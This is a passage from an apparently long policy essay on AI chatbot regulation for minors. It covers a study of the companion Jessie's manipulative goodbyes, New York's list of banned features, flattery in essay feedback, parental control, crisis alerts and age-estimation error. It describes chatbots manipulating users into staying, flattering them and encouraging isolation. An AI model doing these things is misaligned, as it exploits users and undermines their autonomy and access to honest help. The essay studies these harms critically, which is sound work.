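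De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults, with an average age of 42, chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. After a plain farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When Jessie replied that she wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They stayed for 42 seconds when she pleaded that she existed only for them, and for 63 seconds when she pretended to grab them by the arm.

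Some people stayed because they were curious after a hint of one more thing, and others wrote back to complain because they were angry. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued, 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite, including one who reassured Jessie that she had been "more than enough".

These delays are small, and the participants had no prior relationship with Jessie and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. A plain farewell also gives people less to reply to. Another experiment by the same team found that manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to abandon an app and criticise it to others, so companies may have a commercial reason to stop using them. Still, the Jessie experiment comes closer to undue influence than a debate about rail policy does, because the chatbot kept many people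 talking while they were trying to leave, without giving them a new reason to stay.

### Whether age is the wrong dividing line

All of these experiments tested adults. If world-champion debaters cannot match AI at persuasion, and a 42-year-old stays in a chatbot conversation out of politeness after saying goodbye, it seems odd to stop protecting people at 18. On this argument, a manipulative reply is the same whoever reads it, so the duty not to manipulate should rest on the system and cover every user. Lewis similarly wanted to extend minors' protection from fine print to adults, because neither group reads it.

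A universal duty also has practical advantages. The company can comply without knowing anyone's age, so it has no reason to collect identity documents, and a 15-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult keeps the protection. The duty would also cover the general products that children tend to use instead of those made for them. Hallitschke and colleagues cite a survey in which only 4% of children with access to a child-centred AI service named a school or educational one as the AI they used most. In Estonia, students used other chatbots more than the learning app their national programme provided, and commonly complained that the app asked too many questions.

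One reply is that minors may suffer more than adults from the same manipulation. A 14-year-old who stays online an extra hour at midnight loses sleep before school, and she may still be learning from her chatbot how people who love each other behave. Flattery may also work better on her than on an adult. These are good reasons to give minors more protection, but they do not justify manipulating adults.

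Adults also have a stronger claim to choose for themselves. The widower may fully understand that his companion is an AI and still want it to remember his wife's name and wish him goodnight. A legislature that banned such companions for everyone because they might harm teenagers would be treating him as a child. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that banned books for everybody because they might corrupt the young.

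The widower chose a companion so that he would have someone to talk to in the evening. That does not mean he agreed to everything it might do, and he probably does not want it to make him feel guilty whenever he goes to bed. Some adults might enjoy a character who begs them to stay, so the company can offer this as a setting that they switch on.

Lawmakers can also combine minimum rules for everyone with stricter rules for minors. Everyone in a car has to wear a seat belt, and new drivers also face limits on driving at night. The minimum rules could forbid chatbots from lying about being machines, obstructing users who want to leave, and turning users against outside help. The stricter rules for minors could cover romance, memory and emotional role-play. The minimum rules should ban only what almost no informed adult would want, or adults will be held to a standard meant for children.

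### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York's new chatbot law is a good test of where that floor should be. Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's earlier law on AI companions had no special duties towards minors. The new law, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bars companies from offering minors twelve kinds of feature. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

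Despite its title, the law covers almost any chatbot that can hold a conversation. It exempts workplace systems, as well as customer-service bots and research or technical assistants that cannot discuss anything outside their purpose.

The law also affects adults. A company may give the listed features to a New York user only if it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor, and the user's own statement is not enough. A company that does not want to check ages must therefore remove the features for everyone in the state. Popular AI (2026) points out in the newsletter article *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* that adults may face age checks to keep the features.

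For each feature, it is worth asking why an adult should be exposed to it:

| What the law keeps from minors | A reason to allow it for adults | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is a human or living character, or feels human emotions | Fiction and role-play that the user understands | Age tier, with a ban on real deception for all |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role of authority | A companion or coach that the user chose | Age tier |
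| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals | A frank view of two job offers, for example | Allow opinions for all, ban appeals that pressure people to stay or pay |
| Flattery or sycophancy | A pep talk on request | Partly universal |
| Raising the user's emotions unprompted | A kind question after a bereavement | Age tier |
| Using health or personal details from over 12 hours ago or an earlier session | Continuity for someone with a long illness | User's choice for adults |
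| Deceiving users about being a machine without feelings | None | Universal ban |
| Other simulated companionship or deception that the attorney general identifies | Depends on the feature | Decide case by case |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | None, if the rule leaves room for safety information | Universal ban |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | None | Universal ban |
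| Putting engagement above safety safeguards | None | Universal ban |
| Sexually explicit material, including child sexual abuse material | Explicit material is legal for adults, abuse material never is | Age tier, with a ban on abuse material for all |

An adult loses nothing of value if a chatbot stops lying about what it is, promoting self-harm, cutting her off from help or sacrificing her safety to keep her online. The case for a ban that protects users of all ages is especially strong for secrecy and isolation, which are classic methods of undue influence. The sisterhood in *Allcard* similarly restricted outside advice.

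Simulated emotional relationships are a harder case because several parts of the law restrict them. A chatbot may not claim to have feelings, imply a relationship with the user or make emotional appeals. Applying these rules to adults would ban simulated relationships entirely, even for people who understand and like them. Chatbots for adults could instead keep the relationship without making users feel guilty for leaving, and Flourish's replies to goodbyes suggest that this is possible.

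The memory rule could backfire for minors. Unlike the memory rule in California's Adam's Law, it has no safety exception. Read literally, it means that if a teenager told a chatbot she wanted to die, the chatbot could not use that information when she returned the next day. It would also stop a recipe assistant from remembering her nut allergy. A regulator would be unlikely to punish a company for remembering either, but a cautious company may delete the information anyway.

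An earlier version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), also barred outputs that promote or facilitate substantial physical harm to others. The final law leaves that out, which is an odd choice for a list of unsafe features, since a victim's interest in not being attacked does not depend on the user's age.

Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes the head of Common Sense Media calling the law the country's strongest on children's AI safety. The group helped develop the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. The Business Council argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, including educational ones. The exemption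 for research and technical assistants, which the earlier version lacked, only partly answers this objection. A homework tutor that can also talk about a student's bad day is still covered, and if it presents itself as the student's tutor, that might count as claiming a professional relationship.

### Encouragement and flattery

The ban on flattery will probably cause the most trouble in ordinary use. According to Popular AI, an early draft barred flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety. The final law drops that condition and does not define flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the law's broad or undefined categories leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

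Suppose a 16-year-old asks a chatbot what it thinks of her history essay, which has a clear argument but little evidence. The chatbot could reply, "Your opening makes the argument clear, and the dock strike is a good example. The third paragraph says wages fell but gives no figures, so I'd look for some." Or it could reply, "This is brilliant. You write better than most adults, and your teacher probably won't appreciate it. I wouldn't change a word."

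The first reply encourages her with true, specific praise of the essay and criticism she can use to improve it. The second, which she may well prefer, is flattery because it praises her more than her work, overlooks the missing evidence and gives her a reason to distrust the person best placed to help.

An inspector could test for the difference by submitting the essay twice, once as written and once with the argument scrambled. If the praise hardly changes, it has little to do with the essay. The test would not settle every case, because good teachers also praise effort, and a nervous beginner may need more warmth than a confident one. But it would flag the second reply without flagging a chatbot just for being pleasant.

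Even the first reply might have broken the law's separate rule against personal opinions if the chatbot had written "I think the dock strike is a good example", although the student would have received the same advice. She asked what it thought, but the rule also covers prompted opinions.

The second kind of reply would serve her father no better. If he asks for comments on a job application and hears that it is perfect, he may miss out on the job. There is a good case for requiring an honest assessment for any user who asks for one, whatever their age. If he asks for a pep talk on the morning of the interview, he knows what he is getting. The same is probably true of his daughter before an exam, but New York's ban makes no exception for praise that a minor requests. The attorney general can issue rules under the law, and could use that power to publish sample replies that do and do not count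 as flattery.

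## Who controls a minor's access: parents, the young person or the state

New York's new law sets rules for how chatbots may praise any minor in the state. Legislators could have left that decision to parents, or to teenagers who had shown that they understood the risk. Lawmakers and judges already use all three approaches to make up for minors' lack of capacity. In Germany, a 15-year-old needs a parent's approval for a phone contract. In England, she can get contraception if a doctor is satisfied that she understands the advice. In the United States, she can't buy beer, even if she is mature and her parents approve.

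Parents can tailor the decision to their child, but some are careless and a few are dangerous. A test of understanding avoids needlessly restricting capable teenagers, but someone qualified has to administer it. A fixed rule is predictable and easy to apply, but it will be wrong for some individuals. Lawmakers disagree about whether parents should be able to override a fixed rule on AI companions. The GUARD Act would bar minors from using them even with parental approval, while the European Parliament has called for a minimum age of 16, with parents able to consent to access from age 13.

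### Evolving capacities

Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' role in guiding their children, "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". The rights, including privacy and access to information, belong to the child. Parents help the child use them, and their say should shrink as the child's abilities grow. A mother might sit beside her son when he uses a chatbot at 7, limit his use at 12 and mostly give advice at 16.

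Article 5 sets no ages and does not specify who decides whether a child is ready. If a mother thinks her 15-year-old is too impulsive for a companion chatbot and the 15-year-old disagrees, both can cite it. The committee that monitors the Convention gave slightly firmer guidance in 2021, advising that parents' monitoring of a child's digital activity should be proportionate and match the child's evolving capacities.

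By that standard, parental controls for AI are crude. A parent linked to a ChatGPT account has the same powers over a 13-year-old as over a 17-year-old. Adam's Law reduces parents' powers only once before 18, at age 16, when it stops requiring an off switch.

### *Gillick* and the mature minor doctrine

In 1980, the UK's health department advised doctors that in exceptional cases they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without telling her parents. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters, asked the courts to declare this advice unlawful. She lost by three votes to two in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985).

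Lord Scarman reasoned that parents have the power to decide for a child only because she needs it, so the power ends when she has enough understanding and intelligence to decide for herself. Lord Fraser set more conditions. The doctor must be satisfied that the girl understands the advice, that he can't persuade her to tell her parents, that she is likely to have sex anyway, that her health would probably suffer without contraception, and that her interests require it.

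These two tests would lead to different rules for AI. Scarman's would let a 15-year-old choose romantic role-play with a chatbot if she fully understood it. Fraser's would also require somebody to conclude that it was good for her, which is much harder to show for romantic role-play than for contraception.

English courts later limited the young person's say over treatment. In *Re W* (1992), the Court of Appeal authorised treatment for a 16-year-old with anorexia who had refused it. A competent minor's refusal is therefore easier to override than her consent.

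Some American states have a similar rule, the mature minor doctrine. In *Cardwell v. Bechtol* (1987), a 17-year-old saw an osteopath for back pain without telling her parents, and the family later sued him for treating her without parental consent. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that she could consent for herself. It presumed that minors under 14 lack capacity and that those 14 or over have it. Evidence about the individual can overturn either presumption, except for children under 7.

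Full individual assessment would work badly for access to chatbots. The doctor in Gillick meets the patient, decides about one treatment and answers to a professional regulator. A chatbot company would assess millions of strangers for a product with no fixed purpose, and it would gain a customer each time it found one mature. Tennessee's presumptions are more practical. A law could presume, for example, that a 16-year-old is mature enough to turn on a chatbot's memory unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

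### Why minors can get health advice in confidence

Teenagers can often see a doctor without their parents knowing, even if they can't bind themselves to a phone contract. Every US state lets at least some minors consent to treatment for sexually transmitted infections. California lets children aged 12 or over consent to outpatient counselling if the professional finds them mature enough, but the professional must involve a parent unless that would be inappropriate.

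Some teenagers would go without medical care rather than let their parents find out. This explains better than any difference in competence why a 15-year-old might be allowed to consent to an antibiotic but not to a phone contract. Reddy, Fleming and Swain (2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at family-planning clinics in Wisconsin, and 59% said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment, if the clinics had to tell their parents about prescribed contraceptives. The question was hypothetical, so the answers may overstate what the girls would have done, but even half that number would be a serious problem. An untreated infection can also spread to other people, while waiting a few days for a parent to sign a phone contract does little harm.

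The fear of discovery also applies to private questions to a chatbot. A girl whose period is late may not ask anyone about it if her father will read the transcript. The GDPR sets minimum ages for consenting to data processing, but one of its recitals states that preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child should not need a parent's consent.

A chatbot company lacks the doctor's training and professional duty of confidence, and it may have commercial uses for what the girl tells it. Adam's Law partly addresses these problems. The text that GovBuddy reproduces bars a company from selling personal information that a companion chatbot gathers from a minor, and from using a minor's conversations to target advertising at her. It also bars the chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat her unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device.

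There is a good case for keeping individual questions about health, sexuality or abuse private from parents. The case is weaker for an AI companion that a 14-year-old talks to for three hours every night, because his parents may then not know about the relationship as well as the questions. A reasonable compromise is to let parents see how long he uses it and which features are turned on, but not what he writes.

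### The case for parental control

Parents know things about their child that no legislature can. A mother may know that her 13-year-old son has stopped seeing his friends, or that he depends on a chatbot's voice mode because he is dyslexic. She can loosen a rule for a school project and tighten it a week later. She also has to live with the result if she gets it wrong, unlike a company's product team.

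Families also legitimately disagree about religion, sex and how much freedom a 14-year-old should have. American constitutional law gives parents' views great weight. In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), the Supreme Court presumed that natural affection leads parents to act in their children's interests.

Citron, in *Youth Privacy's Constitutional Reckoning*, objects to building privacy law on these parental rights. The rights grew out of lawsuits by parents who wanted to pass on their religious beliefs, and she argues that protecting a child's data from companies is a very different task. She is right about data, since approving an advertising tracker does not pass on a parent's faith. But a chatbot discussing the existence of God with an 11-year-old is much closer to what those parents were fighting over. Even so, constitutional rights restrict the government and don't oblige a private company to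 offer parental controls.

### The case against relying on parents

In *Rethinking Youth Privacy*, Citron and Waldman (2025) argue that what they call the parental control model fails nearly everyone except the companies that press for it. Parents can't meaningfully limit how much data a company collects, even about themselves, so asking for their consent mostly shifts the responsibility onto them. Managing settings and alerts also takes time, and parents who work nights have less of it. In a survey the paper cites, mothers did more of the monitoring than fathers.

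They also argue that teenagers need privacy from their parents to form close relationships and become independent. Children who feel spied on hide more of what they do, which can put them at greater risk. Citron and Waldman cite research that linked parental monitoring apps with more online victimisation of teenagers, though some parents may have installed the apps because their children were already in trouble. According to *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025), teenagers value online privacy highly but appreciate rules that are fair and negotiable.

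The strongest evidence against a general right to monitor comes from unsafe homes. Citron and Waldman report that parents have beaten LGBTQ+ children or thrown them out after learning of their identities from their private online activity. Tech Policy Press' *Legalized Helicopter Parenting and the Constricted Identities of Teenagers on Social Media* criticises the SCOPE Act, a Texas law, for making a minor's access to social media depend on a parent's ability to monitor it. This condition is hard on teenagers who have an abusive parent or are in foster care.

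Adam's Law avoids that bargain because a minor can use a chatbot without linking a parent's account. But only a parent can change the default limits, so a 17-year-old whose parents take no interest can't get more than two hours a day. Emancipated minors, whom a court has freed from their parents' control, seem to be even worse off, because the law does not count their parents as parents for this purpose and gives nobody else the power to change the settings. Read literally, the law prevents an emancipated 17-year-old from turning on notifications, even though she can rent her own flat.

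Bernstein's *Gatekeeping Screen Time* compares parents and companies as gatekeepers. Some laws make companies change addictive designs, while others make them give parents tools to block or monitor. She thinks the parental tools fail when used alone because children keep asking, the settings are complicated, and tired parents give in. She argues that technology companies would rather avoid both kinds of law but, if they have to choose, prefer parental tools, which shift the blame to parents and leave children online.

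Bernstein still sees a role for parents, if lawmakers impose duties on companies first or at the same time. Otherwise, she warns, broad parental-control laws could block stronger laws. OpenAI only partly fits this political prediction, because it has asked European lawmakers both to promote parental controls and to require under-18 safety policies from AI providers. Adam's Law meets Bernstein's condition, because its rules on chatbot conduct and its parental controls take effect on the same day.

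### How many parents use controls, and what they want

In a survey that Microsoft published in 2024, cited by Citron and Waldman, 90% of parents of children aged 6 to 12 said they tried to monitor their children's digital activities, compared with 40% of parents of those aged 13 to 17. Parents may be giving teenagers more independence, in line with Article 5, or they may be giving up, as Bernstein would expect.

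Far fewer seem to use the tools inside a particular app. Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and that about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Adam's Law tries to increase the use of parental controls on chatbots by requiring companies to promote them with reminders and tutorials. From 2028, companies must also test every two years whether parents and children can find and use the safety features.

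Data on AI controls are scarcer. For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18. Of the 21 whose child had used a chatbot, 11 had monitored or adjusted that use. The sample is too small to estimate a national rate, and the true rate is probably lower, since 23 of the 24 parents had used chatbots themselves. Driscoll and colleagues also cite a survey in which 64% of parents did not know that their teenager had used generative AI.

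The interviews are more useful on what parents want. Each parent read up to 12 simulated exchanges. The researchers had picked these because four other parents found them realistic and disagreed about how worrying they were. In one, a child asks for the easiest way to open a door without a key, and the chatbot declines to help. One parent thought the chatbot seemed broken, because the question could be read in more than one way.

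Parents wanted explanations at least as much as refusals. Nineteen wanted the chatbot to correct the child's understanding, for example by explaining a risk, 17 wanted it to ask what the child meant or offer emotional support, and 14 wanted it to refuse or leave something out. Most preferred an alert about worrying activity to constant supervision. Existing controls mainly switch functions on and off and offer little of this.

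The parents had a broad idea of worrying activity, however. Twenty of them saw possible harmful intentions in at least one child's question, such as a request for a really mean joke about a schoolmate. If requests like that set off alerts, teenagers would soon learn which questions reach their parents and take those questions elsewhere. One parent disliked the thought that a child might confide in a chatbot because it "will not reveal" the conversation, but that privacy is the main attraction for a teenager with an embarrassing medical question. The researchers interviewed no children, so the study can't show where parents and children might agree.

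### A 16-year-old who is afraid of her father

Suppose a 16-year-old in California tells a chatbot that she has been harming herself and may do something worse before morning. She also says that her father, whose parental account is linked to hers, hits her, and that she is terrified of how he would react if he found out.

| | Adam's Law, from July 2027 | OpenAI's current alerts | A *Gillick*-style rule |
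|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts action | The company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm | Trained reviewers find a serious self-harm concern | A clinician judges her understanding, her interests and the danger |
| Does her father find out? | He should not, if telling him risks serious harm to her | Probably, unless a reviewer makes an exception | No, if telling him would endanger her |
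| What happens about the violence? | The chatbot may give her information about abuse | It is not a listed reason for an alert | The clinician would normally involve child protection services |

Eichen and Leong summarise Adam's Law as a choice between notifying a linked parent and giving the child a direct way to reach 988, the national crisis line, or an equivalent. The statute calls for notifying the parent only if doing so does not risk a threat of serious harm to the child. If a girl says her father might hurt her if he were told, and the company believes her, it should connect her to 988 and not notify him. If it tells him anyway and he attacks her, she may be able to sue. The law's memory limits would not stop the company from considering what she said about him weeks earlier.

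The final law is better for her than an earlier version, which, according to the California Legislature's analysis, would have required notifying a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk.

Another provision could still expose her. The company must notify a parent, if practicable, when it knows that a child has "engaged in serious self-harm based on the child user's conversations", and this provision does not repeat the exception for dangerous homes. The quoted phrase could mean that the conversations led to the self-harm, or only that the company learned of it from them. On the second reading, the girl could trigger a notice just by admitting that she has hurt herself badly. The company could contact her mother instead, or argue that warning a violent father is not practicable, but it would be safer for legislators to repeat the exception. The company must also keep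 the relevant conversations for at least three years, and parents can still request a child's personal information as far as California's privacy statute allows. Her father could try to use such a request to read what she said about him.

Under the rules in OpenAI's help pages, her father would receive a brief description of the concern but no transcript. He would not see her accusation, but a violent man would still learn that his daughter has been confiding in somebody. The pages mention no exception for a dangerous parent, though a human reviewer might well make one. She can unlink the accounts at any time, but ChatGPT then notifies him. When it introduced the alerts, OpenAI said it would rather raise some false alarms than stay silent. Even a correct alarm could get this girl hurt, though the policy is sensible in homes where a false alarm leads only to an awkward conversation.

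A 1969 statute lets 16-year-olds consent to medical treatment, so an English doctor would not need *Gillick* to treat her, but he would still follow its approach in handling her secret. He would try to persuade her to tell an adult she trusts. If her life were in danger, he could break her confidence and choose whom to tell, such as a hospital, a social worker or her grandmother. Acute distress might leave her unable to make a competent decision, but even then her father would not necessarily be the right person to call.

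A chatbot can't be trusted with that judgement, and a reviewer who reads the conversation can't ask her questions. A 988 counsellor can, so the crisis line is the closest available substitute for the doctor. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) cites a study that linked the launch of 988 to nearly 4,400 fewer youth suicide deaths than projected, a difference of 11%. Those figures imply about 40,000 expected deaths, far too many to be minors alone, so the study must have included many young adults. It also compared deaths with a projection and does not show how many teenagers would call because a chatbot offered them a button.

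For a girl with a loving father, offering only a crisis line may be worse than also alerting him, because she can ignore the 988 button, while an alert could bring him from the next room. Yet Adam's Law lets a company offer 988 in every case and never notify a parent before serious harm occurs. A company may choose this if it fears lawsuits over alerting dangerous fathers. Legislators could instead require companies to offer 988 and notify a parent unless something suggests danger at home.

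OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature might handle both girls better. It lets an adult user choose one person whom ChatGPT may notify about a serious concern involving suicide. A 16-year-old can't use it, and her alerts go to whichever parent linked an account. If older teenagers could name an adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, OpenAI could alert that person without first working out whether a parent was violent. Some parents would resent learning about a crisis from an aunt. A teenager might also name an adult who is no safer than her father, so OpenAI would need to check who the contact was.

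## Where to draw age lines, how many to draw and what errors cost

Whoever controls a minor's access to AI has to give up that control either on a fixed birthday or once somebody judges that the young person is ready. Nearly all AI rules use birthdays, so lawmakers have to pick one, decide how many smaller steps should come before it, and work out how companies can determine a user's age.

### Birthdays or individual assessments

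A state that wants to let mature teenagers turn on a companion chatbot's memory could allow it for everyone aged 16 or older, or it could have a trained assessor interview each teenager who asks.

Interviewing each applicant seems fairer than setting a fixed age limit, because an interviewer could admit a steady 15-year-old and turn away an impulsive 17-year-old. But two assessors may disagree about the same applicant, an autistic teenager may interview badly, and well-off parents can pay for coaching. A fixed age limit misclassifies many people because maturity varies so much within an age group, but it doesn't depend on accent or income, and a teenager who is too young only has to wait.

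Interviews would also be expensive. At half an hour each, a million of them would take 500,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 280 people, and teenagers who failed would presumably try again. A birthday is also easier to plan around, because teenagers know the date years ahead and the company can check its own compliance without guessing whether a regulator would agree with its assessment of a teenager's maturity.

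A fixed age limit should also require less private information than an assessment, but this advantage shrinks online. A company that doesn't trust the birthdates users enter may estimate their ages from their behaviour, as OpenAI does, which means collecting much of the information an assessor would have wanted.

A fixed age is therefore the better general rule, with exceptions allowed where someone qualified already knows the young person. For example, a therapist could ask for an AI's memory to stay on for a 15-year-old patient, without the state having to assess every other 15-year-old.

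### One day before and one day after turning 18

A Californian who turns 18 on 10 September 2027, after the main rules of Adam's Law have started, will be free of all the law's limits on time, notifications and romance that day. The day before her birthday, the law treats her almost the same as a boy who turned 16 that week, although he is nearly two years younger.

Any age line will separate people who are nearly identical, and moving it only changes which people it separates. But lawmakers can control how much changes at the line, and the rise in fatal crashes at 18 is one reason not to change everything at once.

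Chatbots add a problem that cars don't have. A companion that talked to this girl for three years under a ban on romance could start flirting on her birthday, using the trust it gained while she was a child. One remedy is to keep the teen protections on until she turns them off herself, one at a time. Another is to require that a romantic character start without access to her earlier conversations. Lawmakers could also spread the changes out, perhaps allowing notifications at 16 and longer sessions at 17. Each step would be smaller, but the company would have to verify more age thresholds.

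### How lawmakers chose their numbers

In a non-binding resolution of November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16, or 13 with a parent's consent. The limit would cover social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, according to the European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. The European Parliament (2025) reasons in the resolution that minors are more vulnerable to AI companions because their cognitive abilities are still developing. This gives some support for 16, because calm reasoning levelled off at about that age in the 11-country study by Icenogle and colleagues. It doesn't explain why a parent's consent should be enough at 13 but not at 12.

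The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed different ages in its KIDS Act of 17 September 2026. Children under 13 generally could not have accounts on the social media and video services it covers. Those aged 13 and 14 could use limited accounts set up by a parent for at most an hour a day, and teenagers could open their own accounts from 15. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to approve the act.

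The KIDS Act sets no minimum age for AI chatbots. According to Galissaire's *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (2026), Article 14 would let children under 13 use them if a parent enables and controls access. Chatbot providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency, leave memory of earlier conversations off by default, and evaluate risks before launch. Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026) describes chatbots as disabled by default for all minors. This is stricter than the rule Galissaire describes, but Xinhua may be referring to chatbots built into other services.

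Galissaire asks why a 12-year-old should be able to use an AI companion with a parent's permission but not hold a social media account. She accepts that there may be good reasons, but wants evidence for them. Her own evidence suggests that relying on parents may be too optimistic. In a YouGov survey of French families, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Only 32% of parents felt sufficiently supported in helping their children with AI.

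To explain the choice of 15, the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* argues that one age across the EU would replace diverging national rules. That is a reason to set a single age, but 14 or 16 would work equally well. *The Commission unveils its EU Kids Act on Thursday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the age was still in dispute days before the announcement, with the Commission's expert panel recommending 13 and France wanting 15. A table in the panel's report for the Commission shows that 15 was the age member states had most often proposed or considered, in 12 of the 27 countries, so it looks like a political compromise.

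The panel gave reasons for choosing 13, an age it also applied to AI companions. Its co-chair, Maria Melchior, says in ICT&health's *Children under 13 aren't ready to go online alone* (2026) that the choice rested on developmental stages rather than a single study. Children of 10 to 12 are starting to seek their peers' approval but are still learning to manage their emotions. She also cites American data that, according to the article, link getting a first smartphone at 12 rather than 13 to a higher risk of depression a year later. That link is a correlation, and it concerns phones, not chatbots. Her last reason is that 13 matches the age for data consent in many European countries. The same age came into American practice through COPPA, so lawmakers are to some extent relying on each other's choices.

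National ages for data consent don't follow a consistent theory either. In the panel's table, Germany lets people consent to data processing at 16 but was considering a minimum age of 13 for social media. Portugal had 13 for data processing and was considering 16 for social media.

Other governments use more steps:

| Scheme | Ages at which rules change before 18 | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament's resolution | 13, 16 | AI companions with a parent's consent from 13, and without it from 16 |
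| EU KIDS Act, as proposed | 13 for AI (13 and 15 for social media) | A parent must enable access below 13 |
| California | 13 and 16 in the phone's age signal, 16 in Adam's Law | At 16, memory rules loosen and companies no longer have to give parents an off switch |
| China | 3, 8, 12 and 16 in "minor mode", 14 for human-like AI | Guardians must consent to human-like chatbots below 14, and virtual partners are off limits until 18 |
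| Indonesia | 3, 6, 10, 13, 16 | Access depends on both the child's age and the service's risk level |

China's minor mode is a setting for phones, apps and app stores that adjusts content and time limits to a child's age. A 2023 draft allowed 40 minutes a day for children under 8, an hour from 8 to 15, and two hours at 16 and 17. The lines at 8 and 16 match contract law under China's Civil Code, which gives children limited capacity at 8 and treats them as adults from 16 if they support themselves. China's age line of 14 for human-like AI matches the one in its data protection law.

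Indonesia's 2025 regulation classifies services by risk as well as users by age. Children under 13 may have accounts only on low-risk services designed for children, those aged 13 to 15 may use other low-risk services, and those aged 16 and 17 may use high-risk ones, all with a parent's consent. This suits AI better than age limits alone, because a spelling tutor and a virtual girlfriend need not have the same minimum age. But companies make the first assessment of their own services, and they have an incentive to rate the risk low because a low rating lets them admit younger users.

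Indonesia's age bands roughly follow the stages of school and are almost the same as those in the EU panel's report and the UK's 2020 design code for children's services. No known study compares how the same chatbot affects 15- and 16-year-olds, so lawmakers have had to take their numbers from schools, contract law, privacy law or political bargaining. Families already know these numbers, but they are weak evidence that an AI companion is safer at 15 than at 14.

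### How companies find out a user's age

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age band. The main methods fail in different ways:

| Method | Evidence | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A birthdate the user types | A 12-year-old claims to be 30 |
| Operating-system signal | An age entered when somebody sets up the phone | One false entry misleads every app |
| Document check | A passport or driving licence | A teenager borrows a document, or an adult has none |
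| Face estimation | A selfie | A 17-year-old looks 19 |
| Behavioural prediction | Topics, hours of use, age of the account | An adult who often asks about homework looks like a student |

Age estimation from faces has had the most independent testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluated six algorithms in 2024. On visa photographs, the average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years for the best algorithm in 2014. Errors were nearly always larger for women's faces than for men's. These averages include older adults, whose ages are harder to guess, so the errors for teenagers are probably smaller.

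Australia ran a large trial of age assurance in 2025, before its social media rule took effect. In early results, face-scanning tools estimated schoolchildren's ages to within 18 months about 85% of the time. The final report concluded that age assurance could work, but that no single method suited every service. It acknowledged that estimates are unreliable for users within two or three years of an age limit, so companies need a second method for them.

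Vendors' figures need careful reading. Ambrose cites a "positive rate" of 99.3% for 13-to-17-year-olds from Yoti, an age-estimation company. In Yoti's papers, that is the share of this group whom its system correctly estimates to be under 25, not how often it can tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

Less is known about behavioural prediction. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one stage classed about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI's policy of applying the teen version when a user's age is uncertain should reduce this error, but it should also put more adults in the teen version. Behavioural prediction may also misclassify different people than a face scan does. A 13-year-old who uses ChatGPT mostly for programming might be classed as older than a 17-year-old who asks about exams.

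California's new age signal relies on an age declared when a device is set up, with no document required. From January 2027, operating systems must ask for the user's age or birthdate during setup and tell apps whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or an adult. An app that receives the signal generally counts as knowing the user's age band. Every chatbot on the phone therefore gets the same information, whether a parent entered the child's real age or the child entered a false one. By contrast, the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a bill on AI chatbots, defines an age signal that shows only whether a user has turned 18.

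### A worked example with one line and with bands

Suppose a company's age estimates have normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two years. About two-thirds of estimates then fall within two years of the true age. Two years is a mid-range assumption, since NIST's average error of 3.1 years would imply a standard deviation of nearly four years and the early Australian results would imply about one.

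With a single line at 18, the company places a 17.0-year-old correctly if it estimates her age as below 18. The line is one year above her true age, which is half of the two-year standard deviation. In a normal distribution, 69% of values fall below that point, so the company is right 69% of the time. For a 14.5-year-old, the line is 3.5 years above the true age, or 1.75 standard deviations, and the company is right 96% of the time.

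If the company splits teenagers into bands of 13 to 15 and 16 to 17, its estimate for the 17.0-year-old has to fall between 16 and 18 to place her correctly. That range extends half a standard deviation on either side of her age, so the chance is 38%. For the 14.5-year-old, the estimate has to fall between 13 and 16, within 0.75 standard deviations of the true age, and the chance is 55%.

| True age | One line, 2-year error | Bands, 2-year error | One line, 1-year error | Bands, 1-year error |
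|---|---|---|---|---|
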